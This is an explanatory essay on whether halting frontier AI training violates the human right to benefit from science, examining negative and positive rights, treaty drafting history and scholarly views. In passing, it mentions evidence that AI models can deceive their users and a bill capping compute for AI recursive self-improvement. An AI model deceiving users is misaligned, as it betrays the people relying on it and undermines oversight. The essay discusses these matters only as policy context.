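# Does restricting AI violate the right to benefit from science? Negative and positive readings of the right

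## What is the right to benefit from science, and what makes a right negative or positive?

The right to benefit from science is a human right to share in scientific progress and its products, such as medicines. The United Nations General Assembly proclaimed it in 1948, and a 1966 treaty made it binding on the states that ratify it. Lawyers often call it "the right to science", which covers both taking part in scientific progress and enjoying its benefits. The right is relevant to AI because some opponents of slowing AI development make a very similar moral claim. They expect AI to speed up medical research, so they argue that a pause would deprive people of future cures they need.

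Suppose a government orders a one-year halt to training AI models more powerful than those already in use, because it fears that such models could cause a catastrophe. A patient with an incurable disease objects that the halt violates her right to benefit from science, because she had hoped the next models would help researchers find a treatment in her lifetime. The government answers that it has taken nothing from her, since she had no treatment before the halt and has none now.

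This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how likely the models were to produce a treatment in time. But even if both sides agree that the treatment would have arrived, they can still disagree about whether the government has violated a right, because they may have different kinds of right in mind.

### The treaty wording

The right to benefit from science appears in Article 27 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), which gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration sets common standards, which later treaties turned into legal obligations. The treaty that covers science is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) ("the Covenant"), which 173 of the UN's 193 member states have ratified.

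In Article 15(1)(b) of the Covenant, states recognise the right of everyone "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Article 15(2) commits them to taking steps to conserve, develop and spread science and culture. In Article 15(3) they "undertake to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity".

Article 15(2) plainly calls for action and Article 15(3) for restraint. Article 15(1)(b), the text that best supports the patient's claim, does not specify what anyone must do, or stop doing, so that she can "enjoy" the benefits. The Covenant's drafters were more definite elsewhere. In Article 8 they promised non-interference by ruling out restrictions on joining a trade union, except those that the law prescribes and that a democratic society needs for a few listed purposes. In Article 13 they promised to provide a service, primary education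 "available free to all".

Two general articles apply to every right in the treaty. Article 2(1) obliges each state to work towards full realisation "progressively" and "to the maximum of its available resources", so a poor country does not breach the treaty merely by failing to fulfil every right at once. Article 4 allows a state to limit a right if the limit is set by law, is compatible with the nature of the right, and has the sole purpose of promoting "the general welfare in a democratic society".

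### Claims, liberties and duties

People use the word "right" for several different things, and the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) developed a vocabulary for distinguishing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines one of his terms, the *claim*, as follows: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a *duty* to A to do it. For example, an employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to her to pay them.

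A has a *liberty* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. (Hohfeld called this a "privilege".) Someone who sees a shell on a beach has a liberty to pick it up, because she has no duty to leave it there. Her liberty puts no duty on other people, so another walker who gets to the shell first does her no wrong.

Hohfeld made the same point with the example of a shrimp salad. Its owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to leave him alone while he tries. He violates nobody's rights if he eats it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he gets none does not violate his rights either. Hohfeld thought it a plain error in logic to infer from a person's liberty that others have a duty not to interfere. He treated whether they should have such a duty as a separate question of justice and policy.

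The patient has a liberty to take any new treatment that becomes available, and the halt doesn't change that. If her right to science were only a liberty, she would have no complaint. The AI companies are in a different position, because they had a liberty to train larger models before the halt and now have a duty not to. The patient is a beneficiary of research (someone who stands to gain from it), not a researcher. To have a complaint of her own, she needs a claim against the government, which means the government must owe her some duty.

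### Negative and positive rights

Philosophers classify claims as negative or positive by what they require of others. A *negative right* is a claim that others not do something to the holder or interfere with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the right against assault as its classic example, and a stranger honours that right by walking past. A *positive right* is a claim that others do something for the holder or give her something. The standard case is a right to welfare assistance, which requires someone to provide money or services. A bare liberty is neither, since it places no duty on anyone.

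A single right often has both positive and negative parts. The right to education in Article 13 of the Covenant, for example, requires the state to provide free primary schooling. It also bars the state from using the article to interfere with people who set up their own schools, as long as those schools meet minimum standards.

Perhaps for this reason, human-rights lawyers tend to classify the state's duties rather than the right itself. They distinguish duties to respect, to protect and to fulfil. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, applied this scheme to science in its *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), or General Comment 25.

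To *respect* the right, a state must not interfere, directly or indirectly, with people's enjoyment of it. The Committee's examples include ending censorship and arbitrary limits on internet access. To *protect* it, a state must prevent other people and organisations from interfering, for instance by ensuring that universities and laboratories do not discriminate. To *fulfil* it, a state must use laws, budgets and programmes to bring about full enjoyment of the right. Here the Committee lists education policies, grants and adequate financing.

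The duty to respect corresponds to a negative right and the duty to fulfil to a positive one. The duty to protect corresponds to both. If a university turns a student away because she is a woman, she has a negative claim against the university, which should not have excluded her, and a positive claim against the state, which should intervene. The Committee interprets the right to science as including both freedoms and entitlements, though there are competing interpretations.

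### Two versions of the patient's complaint

The patient can now put her complaint to the government in either of two ways:

- "You stopped what was coming to me."
- "You did not give me what I need."

Both sentences are about the same halt, the same missing treatment and the same patient, who dies of her disease. The charge in the first is that the government failed to respect a negative right, and in the second that it failed to fulfil a positive one.

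The two complaints differ in what she has to show. To say that the government stopped something, she needs a *baseline*, a situation to compare the halt with, and she has to argue that the right one is a world in which the companies kept training. Compared with that world, the halt took something away. When the government replies that she never had a treatment, it uses a different baseline, what she had the day before the order. To say "You did not give me what I need", she doesn't have to make any claim about what was coming. She could say it to a government that had never restricted AI and had simply spent too little on her disease.

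They also call for different remedies. If the government wronged her by stopping the research, it puts that right by lifting the halt, and it owes her nothing more for that wrong even if the treatment is never developed. If it wronged her by leaving her without treatment, lifting the halt may be neither sufficient nor necessary. The government could keep the halt in place for the full year, pay for other research into her disease, and fully answer her complaint if that research succeeded in time.

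The government's defences under the Covenant would also differ. If accused of interference, it would argue under Article 4 that the halt is a lawful limit that serves the general welfare. If accused of failing to provide, it could ordinarily plead limited resources under Article 2(1). That plea sounds strange here, because letting private companies continue their work would have cost the treasury little or nothing. This is some reason to think that a ban is better described as interference. But it doesn't yet show that the ban interferes with the patient rather than with the companies whose work has stopped.

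### Why the choice matters

Many philosophers hold that negative rights are more *stringent* than positive ones, meaning that overriding them takes more justification. Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* distinguishes rights to non-interference from rights to goods or services, and argues that interfering typically requires more justification than refusing to provide. In her example, we may not deprive a man of his property, but we need not help him keep it, even where the overall balance of good and bad would be the same. Foot accepted that negative rights can sometimes be overridden, as in Elizabeth Anscombe's case of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading.

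Warren Quinn agreed with Foot about the ranking but cautioned that how easily a right can be outweighed doesn't determine how bad it is to violate it without justification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. A householder's right to keep out the police is easier to outweigh than her right to keep out ordinary citizens, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. So if the patient's right is positive, it will be easier to outweigh, but a government that ignored it for no good reason might still seriously wrong her.

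Some legal systems, including American constitutional law, build in a similar ranking. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), county social workers had recorded suspicious injuries to a small boy, Joshua DeShaney, over many months but left him with his father, who then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Joshua and his mother sued under the constitutional clause that forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to three. The majority read the clause as a limit on what the state may do, which generally confers "no affirmative right to governmental aid", even aid that a person needs to stay alive. The Court held that the state does owe care to people, such as prisoners, whose freedom to look after themselves it has taken away. A patient who told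 an American court only that the government had not given her what she needs would probably fail under this clause, because she would have to argue that the government had stopped something.

The ranking has critics. Devine (1987), in *Acting and Refraining/Intention and Foresight*, wrote that negative duties are commonly thought to be more stringent, and that it is almost as commonly thought that this view needs defending, above all against those who see it as an excuse for the wealthy and secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further doubts. Henry Shue has argued that securing people's positive rights can be just as morally urgent. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein point out that a citizen who wants the state to enforce her right against assault is asking for a service, and that a legal system that deters assault may cost more than a welfare programme.

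Positive rights also face a difficulty. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, observes that the existence of duties to give aid is controversial, while nobody disputes the duty not to harm others. Onora O'Neill has given one reason for this. Even where no institutions exist, everyone can know that they have a duty not to assault a given person, but without a health system it is unclear who would have a duty to treat her. Under the Covenant, the patient can at least identify the state as owing her a duty. If she makes a purely moral claim to a cure that nobody has invented yet, she first has to explain who owes it to her.

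The people the government meant to protect can also claim a right not to have others expose them to *catastrophic risk*, a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. They can cite the right to "life, liberty and security of person" in Article 3 of the Universal Declaration. Philosophers dispute whether imposing a mere risk on someone can violate her rights. If it can, this right looks negative at first sight, and on Foot's ranking a patient with only a positive right would start at a disadvantage against it.

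## Does the right forbid interference with science, require states to provide its benefits, or both?

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets the right to science as both a set of freedoms that states must not interfere with and a set of benefits that they must help provide. Its general comments guide states but don't bind them, and other readers emphasize different parts of Article 15. Some treat the right mainly as a protection for research, some as a claim to the products of research, and some as a right to take part in science. An opponent of an AI restriction can draw on each of these readings, but a patient waiting for a cure has a much stronger claim under some than under others.

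### How freedom entered the text

The right began as a right to share in the benefits of science, which Chile proposed to the UN Commission on Human Rights in January 1947, borrowing from a draft American declaration of rights. *The origin and contested meaning of freedom* (Kinzelbach, 2024) traces how freedom was later added, and cites an earlier historian who found nothing to suggest that the American drafters had free inquiry in mind.

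Delegates first argued about what science was for. The atomic bombings and the trial of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg were still recent. In 1948 the Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, proposed an amendment saying that science should serve the progress of mankind, peace and international cooperation. Several delegations liked these goals but feared that governments would use them to justify controlling scientists. Saudi Arabia's delegate said it could take generations to tell whether an action had contributed to progress. Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, refused to put science "at the service of politics". The delegates rejected the Soviet amendment by 25 votes to ten, with seven abstentions.

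On 20 November 1948, three weeks before the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration, the Peruvian delegate José Encinas proposed adding the word "freely" to what became Article 27. He argued that it was not enough to promise everyone a part in the "cultural, artistic and scientific life of the community", because without complete freedom there could be "no creation worthy of man". His amendment passed by 38 votes to none, with two abstentions. Article 27 now begins with a right "freely to participate in the cultural life of the community" before it turns to the arts and science. Read strictly, "freely" governs only cultural life, but Encinas plainly meant it to cover science as well.

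When states negotiated the Covenant in the 1950s, they expanded this adverb into Article 15(3), the undertaking to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Encinas had appealed to human dignity, but the negotiators gave a different reason. René Maheu of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, warned delegates in 1957 that without respect for freedom of mind they might destroy what they were trying to protect. The Chinese delegation, which then represented the government in Taiwan, said that to restrict scientists "would be to impede progress". This argument is more useful to a beneficiary than the appeal to dignity, because it implies that the scientist's freedom is valuable to everyone who stands to gain from the results.

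The word "indispensable" also caused a dispute. In 1953 Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, wanted to remove it because states could take it to mean that they owed scientists only as much freedom as research strictly needed. The Philippines agreed, and warned of a "limiting or nullifying" effect if each state could decide how much freedom was needed. The United Kingdom insisted on keeping the word so that states could restrict science for reasons of national security, public order and morality, and the word stayed. Kinzelbach considers it potentially illiberal and technically unnecessary, since Article 4 already allows limits.

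It does give a government that halts AI training an extra argument, that AI research continues on existing models and so the freedom to train more powerful ones is not indispensable. A researcher could reply that some questions about powerful models can't be studied on weak ones. But she would then be arguing about how much freedom her work needs, which Lie and the Philippines had hoped researchers would not have to do.

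Some delegates cared more about who would benefit. In 1957 India insisted that scientific discoveries should benefit all nations, whatever their level of development, and Pakistan called for much greater efforts to help countries where science had made little progress. But according to the legal scholar Tara Smith, whose work Kinzelbach draws on, the states negotiating the Covenant never discussed how to tell beneficial effects of research from harmful ones.

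The drafting history therefore supports both readings of the right, though the votes on freedom were more dramatic. Those votes should not be read too broadly. The delegates rejected a clause that would have assigned a political purpose to all of science, but they did not vote on whether a state may stop one line of research because it is dangerous. The British position on "indispensable" suggests that at least one influential government wanted to keep that power.

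### Freedoms and entitlements in General Comment 25

In General Comment 25, the Committee says research freedom includes researchers' right to choose the aims and methods of their work, set up autonomous institutions, cooperate across borders, and withdraw from projects that offend their conscience. The Committee adds that this freedom is not absolute, and that states must take positive steps to advance science as well as not interfere with it.

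It then divides the right into freedoms and an entitlement. The freedoms are to take part in scientific progress and to have the freedom that research needs. The entitlement is to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress without discrimination. The Committee writes that together these imply "not only negative, but also positive obligations for States".

Under this sorting, the patient's treatment is a benefit and so falls under the entitlement, but the duty to respect still applies because enjoying the benefits is part of the right. A state can interfere with an entitlement, for instance by forbidding a hospital to use a vaccine it already has. The duty also rules out indirect interference. This helps the patient, because the halt restrains AI companies and affects her only through them.

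The Committee's examples help her argument less, because none concerns a product that hasn't been invented yet. Under the duty to respect, the Committee lists barriers to scientific education and careers, censorship, official disinformation about science, and obstacles to international collaboration among scientists.

The nearest precedent is the Committee's discussion of drug control. International treaties restrict research on substances such as cannabis, despite credible evidence that cannabis can treat certain epilepsies. The Committee calls a prohibition on such research "in principle a limitation of this right", and asks states to weigh the potential health benefits when they restrict the research. It therefore treats a research ban as interference, and counts what patients might gain from research not yet done. The patient's case is weaker than the epilepsy case, however, because she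 has no comparable evidence about a model that no one has trained.

Opponents of a restriction can also cite what the Committee calls availability, meaning that "scientific progress is actually taking place". States should direct their own resources and coordinate other people's efforts to ensure this. A government that orders researchers to stop seems to do the reverse. But during a one-year halt on training more powerful models, scientists could keep using existing ones, and other medical research would continue. Progress would still take place, perhaps more slowly, and the Committee sets no minimum speed. An indefinite ban on all AI research would be much harder to reconcile with availability.

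Under the duty to fulfil, states should use the maximum of their available resources to overcome the "hurdles" that people face in benefiting from new technologies. The patient could call the halt a hurdle that the state itself put up. This reading stretches the passage somewhat, since the Committee was mainly concerned with getting technologies to people who can't afford them or whom institutions exclude.

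The Committee holds that a state can violate the right by omission as well as by action, and that victims need effective remedies in both cases. On its reading, the government can't defeat the patient's complaint merely by showing that the halt only withheld a benefit. It would still have to show that withholding the benefit was acceptable.

### Can a state phase in freedom?

Whether a state may withhold the benefits of science depends partly on Article 2(1), which allows states to fulfil the right gradually. Lawyers call this *progressive realisation*. The Committee still requires states to start immediately or within a reasonably short time, and to take deliberate and concrete steps. The gradual approach suits laboratories, libraries and science teaching, which cost money, better than it suits freedom from censorship, which a government can grant by not interfering.

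Freedom of research came under this principle partly through an accident of drafting. When states divided the Universal Declaration's contents between two treaties, they put most of the classic freedoms, such as freedom of expression, in the covenant on civil and political rights. Kinzelbach suggests that research freedom went into the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights because the Declaration had already grouped science with culture, which suited UNESCO.

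A government could try to exploit this by arguing that it may expand research freedom in stages, too. Article 2(1) covers "the rights recognized in the present Covenant", and the Committee applies gradual realisation to the whole right to science, including the right to participate.

The wording of Article 15 suggests that the duty to respect scientific freedom applies immediately. In its first paragraph states "recognize" rights, the same verb Article 2(1) uses for rights that states may realize gradually. In its third they "undertake to respect" a freedom, which reads like a promise that binds from the start. The Committee also includes the removal of unjustified limits on research among the *core obligations*, which states must implement as a matter of priority. It still lets a state that falls short try to show that it made every reasonable effort with the resources it had, but a government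 would struggle to use that excuse for a ban, since lifting one takes few resources.

So an opponent of the halt gains an advantage if she can frame her complaint as one about freedom, because the government then has to justify the halt now, under Article 4, and can't answer that full freedom will come later. If the patient relies on her entitlement to benefits, the government can reply that people everywhere wait for benefits and that a year's delay is compatible with gradual progress. She can answer that gradual realisation excuses delays caused by a lack of means, whereas this delay was caused by an order. That is a good answer, but it moves her back towards the complaint about freedom, that the state stopped something.

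### The argument for putting freedom first

Some human-rights lawyers think the positive duties have already received too much emphasis. A state with a duty to deliver the benefits of science has a reason to decide which research is useful, and every such decision takes a choice away from scientists. These lawyers don't deny that science should benefit society, but they argue that governments are bad at making it do so.

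The best evidence for reading the right as a ban on interference is the history of discovery. Max Perutz, who shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, believed that scientific creativity arises spontaneously from individual talent, and that a well-run laboratory can foster it and a bureaucracy can kill it, but nobody can organise it. James Watson recalled that he and Francis Crick were told to stop working on DNA. They carried on in secret and discovered the double helix. Penicillin and X-rays were discovered by accident. In 1973 the German Constitutional Court took a similar view, that science follows its own laws and the state should largely not interfere with it. If this is right, a state that steers research to deliver more benefits may produce fewer, and restraint is the best way to serve beneficiaries as well as scientists.

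Kinzelbach shares part of the worry. The Committee asks states in General Comment 25 to prioritize science "in the service of peace and human rights". She agrees with Smith that this revives the Soviet idea of giving science a political purpose, which most states had repeatedly rejected. Mikel Mancisidor, the main author of the General Comment, has written that the Soviet proposal "seemed reasonable enough" outside the logic of the Cold War.

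On the freedom-first reading, the state owes respect for research freedom to everyone who has a right to benefit from science, as well as to scientists. The patient therefore has a negative claim of her own. She can demand that the state leave researchers alone, even though she does no research herself. She can object that the state stopped the people she depends on for treatments, rather than that it stopped her treatment, so she no longer has to prove that a particular treatment was on its way.

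The text permits this reading but doesn't require it. In Article 15(3), states promise to respect freedom, but the article doesn't specify to whom they owe this. Article 15(2) also commits states to taking steps for the development of science, so the right can't be reduced to non-interference.

Applying the argument to AI raises further difficulties. Its supporters want the strongest protection for universities, where researchers can pursue the truth for its own sake, and accept weaker protection for companies that do research for profit. Companies train most of the largest AI models, so the argument is weakest for the research that a halt would affect most. Supporters also commonly count protection from the harmful effects of science as part of the right.

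The stories about DNA and penicillin are stronger evidence that officials can't plan discoveries than that they can't recognise a danger. They do suggest that a government ordering a halt won't know which cures it is giving up, but the patient doesn't know either.

### A claim to the benefits themselves

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, began using obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors adopted forceps only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device he had invented independently. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, contrast this secrecy with Volvo's decision to give other manufacturers royalty-free use of the three-point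 seat belt, which one of its engineers invented in 1959.

The Chamberlens kept a benefit from the women whom other doctors failed to save, but did not interfere with them. If those women had a complaint against the family, a purely negative right would not cover it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, meaning those that could transform many parts of life and create enormous value. In their view, people must actually receive something, whether they use the technology themselves, gain from a public service that uses it, or get a share of the money it makes. An opportunity to benefit is not enough, and neither is an assurance that nobody will be "actively impeded".

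The first of their five arguments is based on human rights. People have a claim to a technology that is necessary, or particularly important, for meeting a basic right. A clear case is a medicine that is the only way to prevent mass deaths in an epidemic. The urgency of the need can override the owner's wish to keep exclusive control.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet important or pervasive enough for such claims to apply widely, although they expect this could change. They also concede that the argument is "capped", because it weakens as people's basic needs are met and no longer applies once everyone's human rights are fulfilled.

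To get beyond the cap they turn to arguments that don't depend on human rights:

- People who can do a great deal of good at a comparatively small cost to themselves should do it.
- It is unfair that a person's place of birth does so much to decide her prospects.
- Technologists profit from a stock of knowledge that people all over the world have built up and still sustain.
- An unjust global economy creates duties of repair, which fall partly on those with the power to help.

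Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that philosophers dispute each of these. Robert Nozick, for example, denied that people who passively benefit from a public good generally owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not passive, because they draw on public knowledge on an industrial scale to build commercial products.

The Covenant is broader than their human-rights argument in one respect. Article 15(1)(b) extends the benefits of science to "everyone" and sets no threshold of need, and the Committee values the right for its own sake as well as for what it contributes to food and health. The cap comes from the narrow idea of human rights they deliberately chose, so a government could not cite it as a limit in the treaty. The Covenant is narrower in another respect, because its duties fall on states, whereas under their argument duties can pass to whoever controls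 a technology when states fail to act.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's position gives only limited support to someone who opposes a halt. The cap does not exclude the patient, because her unmet need is urgent, but the treatment she needs has not been found yet. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept the common view that what people can claim as a basic entitlement depends partly on what the technology of their age makes possible. If researchers find a treatment, she will have a strong claim to receive it. Until then, it is hard to see how it could be part of her basic entitlement. Their position is therefore much more useful for deciding who should get a new treatment than for deciding how soon anyone must develop it.

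The argument that we should do good when it requires little sacrifice comes closest to supporting a duty to develop AI quickly, because it implies that wasting human potential is wrong. But anyone who reasons this way must count possible catastrophes as well as possible cures. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves accept that some restrictions on sharing knowledge may be necessary when a technology has serious potential for harm. They also accept that developers can then deliver its benefits in other ways, such as safe tools and services.

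A supporter of the halt could therefore agree that everyone has a claim to benefit from AI, and promise to share whatever comes after the halt. An opponent who relies on the same claim has to care whether the cures reach people who can't pay for them, and can't treat faster development as sufficient.

### A right to take part in science

Samantha Besson, an international lawyer, has held two different views of what the right protects. In *Science without Borders and the Boundaries of Human Rights* (2015), she said it protects access to the benefits of science, and argued that states and international institutions collectively owe the duties that follow. If so, a patient has a claim to those benefits against other states and international institutions as well as her own government, and one country's halt on AI would be only part of her complaint.

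Her later article, *The ‘Human Right to Science’ qua right to participate in science* (2023), starts from a difference between the right's two founding texts. Under the Universal Declaration, people have a right to share "in scientific advancement and its benefits", while under the Covenant they have a right to "enjoy the benefits". Besson sees a disagreement here over whether the right is to take part in science or to enjoy its benefits passively. She argues for participation and calls science a "participatory good", roughly one that people enjoy by producing it together, such as a conversation.

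The translations support her reading. The Committee points out that the English text of the Declaration says "share", but the equally official French, Spanish and Russian versions use verbs meaning "participate". The Committee also rejects a rigid distinction between scientists who produce knowledge and a public that merely receives the results, and it includes amateur "citizen science" in the right. In a 2024 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's expert on cultural rights, also put participation at the centre of the right, while maintaining that participation and access to science depend on each other.

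The Covenant's wording is the main obstacle to reading the right to science as a right to participate. Its drafters wrote "take part" in the clause on cultural life and "enjoy the benefits" in the next clause, on science, which suggests that they distinguished the two. The Committee answers that science is part of cultural life, and that the drafters meant Article 15 to develop the Declaration's promise. This is a reasonable case for a right to participate somewhere in Article 15, but it doesn't show that the clause on benefits is mainly about participation.

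If Besson is right, the people whom a halt stops from doing science have the clearest complaint against it, and they include amateurs and academics as well as company engineers. Their complaint is a negative one, against interference. A patient who is only waiting for results has a weaker complaint.

She may still have a complaint about how the government decided. The Committee extends participation in scientific progress to "decisions concerning its direction", so she could object if officials ordered the halt without hearing from patients. The natural remedy would be a proper hearing, after which the government might order the halt again. People who fear the new models have the same right to be heard, and a halt that followed a real public debate would satisfy this part of the right. It could still wrong the people who lost the debate, since a right that gave way to every majority would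 protect very little.

Besson also points to duties of anticipation, which require states to look ahead to both the harms and the benefits that science may bring. Besson (2023), in *Anticipation under the Human Right to Science*, notes that the right combines preventing risks with promoting benefits, and that nobody had yet clarified the tension between the two. If she is right about these duties, a government could breach the right to science by ignoring either a foreseeable cure or a foreseeable catastrophe, so the patient and the people who want the halt could cite the same clause of the Covenant against each other.

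## Whose freedom does a restriction on AI research limit?

An order to stop training more powerful AI models limits what companies and their engineers may do, but it does not forbid the patient from doing anything. To argue that the order interferes with her, and doesn't just leave her without help, she has to explain how an order addressed to other people does so.

Like the Committee, Besson (2026), in *The international law of academic freedom*, rejects a strict line between scientists and the people who benefit from their work. But she gives the two groups' rights different content. A researcher may claim a right to organise a scholarly conference, while interested members of the public may claim a right to attend it and read the resulting publications.

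If a government bans the conference, it stops the researcher from doing something. The public loses the chance to attend, though no official has stopped anyone from attending. The patient is in the same position as the public, but she can argue in three ways that the government has interfered with her too.

### Borrowing the researcher's freedom

Under the freedom-first reading, someone who isn't a researcher might argue that researchers have their freedom partly for her sake, so a government that restricts them without good reason also wrongs her.

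This argument shows that her loss counts, so a government can't justify a halt by considering only the companies' profits and the engineers' careers. But someone can benefit from a duty without having a claim to its performance. Suppose a hospital promises to let a surgeon operate as she sees fit because this is best for her patients. The surgeon can release the hospital from its promise without asking the patients, even though they benefit from it.

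The same problem appears if the AI companies agree among themselves to stop training for a year. The patient loses the same thing she would have lost under a government order, but nobody has interfered with a researcher's freedom, so she can't base a claim on it. Even when she can, her claim is no stronger than the researcher's own. If the danger justifies stopping the engineers, it also justifies overriding her claim, because researchers are free for the public's sake, and that public includes the people whom the new models might kill.

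### Accepting what others offer

The patient also has her own interest in being free to obtain and use what others willingly offer. A government that forbids a clinic to sell her a drug interferes with her as well as with the clinic, since she would have been a party to the sale. She would have the same direct complaint if the government ordered a company to withdraw an AI model she already uses to manage her disease.

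Under a halt on AI training, nobody has offered the patient a treatment yet. Companies might have built a model, scientists might have used it to find a treatment, and a manufacturer might then have sold it to her. Similarly, a reader has a strong complaint when the government seizes books she was about to buy from a shop, but a much weaker one when it stops an author from entering a war zone to research his next book.

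A group of patients could strengthen their claim that the halt limits their own freedom by paying a company to train a model for research on their disease, because the halt would then forbid a deal they had made. But few patients could do this, and the deal wouldn't settle the matter for other people it endangers, just as the buyer and seller of explosives can't consent to the risk on their neighbours' behalf.

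### Being cut off from rescue

Finally, she can claim a right that others not prevent her rescue. If someone holds back a swimmer who is about to save a drowning man, the drowning man has his own complaint, whether or not the swimmer had a right to be on the beach or had promised him anything.

This argument would give the patient a claim even before anyone has a treatment to offer her. It assumes that blocking help is more like harming someone than like failing to help, which philosophers dispute. It also fits the drowning man better than the patient, because the swimmer was on his way to a particular person, while the companies were building a general tool that other people might have used to find her treatment.

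### Why should research be free?

How much freedom the patient can derive from researchers' freedom depends on how much researchers have and why they have it. In *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research* (2006), the philosopher Torsten Wilholt examined whether any of three grounds for the freedom of research entitles space scientists to choose their own missions.

One argument for freedom of research appeals to personal autonomy. People need knowledge to direct their own lives, so others should not obstruct their search for it. Wilholt thinks this argument protects an individual's search for knowledge, as long as it doesn't conflict with other rights, but that it doesn't explain why organised science should be free. In a later article, Wilholt (2012) compares science with public roads, which add to everyone's freedom of movement even though nobody demands freedom of road-building.

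Another argument for freedom of research is that it helps knowledge grow. Nobody can tell in advance which ideas will succeed, so it makes sense to let scientists try many. In a lecture in 1711, the German jurist Nicolas Gundling compared the search for truth to climbing a peak through rocks and shrubs, where even careful climbers slip. If the authorities punished everyone who slipped, he asked, who would reach the top? Wilholt also draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who explains how free choice can spread researchers across different approaches. Scientists want credit for being first, so when too many crowd into a popular approach, some do better by trying an unpopular one.

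Wilholt sees several limits to this argument. It supports the freedom of individual researchers and groups, not the independence of science as a whole from outside decisions. It is more convincing for the freedom to choose methods than for the freedom to choose topics, and he points out that industrial researchers have made many innovations while working on topics that others set. Because the argument justifies freedom as a means to knowledge, that freedom can never be worth more to a community than the knowledge it produces.

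The last ground is democracy, because citizens can't judge their government's policies if the government controls the relevant facts. In 1792 the Marquis de Condorcet told the French legislature that no public power should be able to prevent "the development of new truths" that contradict its politics. Wilholt's modern example is the Deep Space Climate Observatory, a satellite for measuring how much sunlight the Earth reflects, a disputed quantity in climate science. NASA shelved the nearly finished satellite under the Bush administration, which had tried to suppress evidence of human-caused climate change. NASA cited the cost of the launch, but Wilholt suspected political influence. He considers this argument strong but narrow, because it covers only politically relevant research and not, for example, the search for dark matter.

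### Do these grounds cover a company training a frontier model?

Autonomy gives little protection to a company that trains a *frontier model*, one at or beyond the current limit of AI capability, because a company isn't a person trying to lead a self-directed life. Its engineers are such people, but a halt on training frontier models leaves them free to think, read, publish and experiment on existing models. A supporter of the halt will also argue that training the next model conflicts with other people's rights.

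The growth of knowledge gives the company a better argument, though at first it seems to fail for the same reason it failed for space scientists. Spaceflight costs so much that only a few projects can go ahead, so the variety of competing approaches that justifies freedom never develops. Similarly, only a few companies can afford to train frontier models.

Wilholt's space scientists, however, wanted a share of limited public money, while AI companies mostly want the government to let them spend their own. A finished model can also serve thousands of research groups, each with its own ideas, so a halt might reduce the variety of approaches in medicine even if it hardly affected the variety of models. The halt also leaves scientists free to look for the patient's cure but takes away one possible method, and Wilholt finds the argument from knowledge most convincing in cases like this. The patient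 most needs this argument because it measures freedom by results, but those results include any disaster.

The argument from democracy protects a different part of the company's work. Voters deciding on a halt need to know what powerful models can do and how dangerous they are. A government that banned safety tests, or the publication of their results, would be doing what Condorcet warned against. The argument supports protecting the training of a commercial product less strongly. Wilholt (2012) also holds that science should be independent of actors about as powerful as governments, so a large AI company that suppressed unwelcome safety findings would itself threaten the freedom it invokes.

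The company might also claim the right under Besson's account, because she extends it to scientific institutions as well as individuals. But she ties this freedom to responsibilities, including scientific integrity, and sees science as a shared practice whose results stay open to challenge. A company that publishes its methods and lets outsiders check its claims fits this description much better than one that keeps everything secret.

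None of the three grounds is absolute. Wilholt (2010) concludes in *Scientific freedom* that an appeal to the principle should start, and never end, a public debate about the ends and means of science.

### Forbidden subjects and dangerous methods

Governments can restrict research because of what scientists might learn or because of how they learn it. The philosopher Stefan Gosepath of Freie Universität Berlin notes broad agreement that morality may limit the means of inquiry, especially when those means violate people's rights. He finds much less agreement on whether morality can ever be a reason to reject what scientists have established. The distinction also matters in law because the Committee places a strict burden of justification on states that limit the content of research.

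A ban on publishing evidence that AI models can deceive their users would restrict content. A ban on training models above a certain size looks like a limit on means, because the government objects to what engineers might create during their research and has no objection to what they might discover. It is comparable to a rule against growing a deadly virus outside a secure laboratory.

The two are harder to separate in AI than this suggests, because a ban on building powerful models also limits what scientists can learn about them. The virus rule lets scientists continue their work in a secure laboratory. A halt on training allows no such exception unless the government exempts training runs that meet strict safety conditions.

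A proposed California law, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has features of both a limit on content and a limit on resources. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The caps would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust them every quarter. The bill resembles a limit on content because it singles out a line of research by its aim. But it restricts only the computing power used for that research, so a lab could still investigate self-improvement on a smaller scale.

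### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union mainly regulates AI once it leaves the laboratory. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be "free of constraint", as Boggio and Romano point out in *Freedom of research and the right to science*. *Recital 25* in the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, states that the Act should "respect freedom of science".

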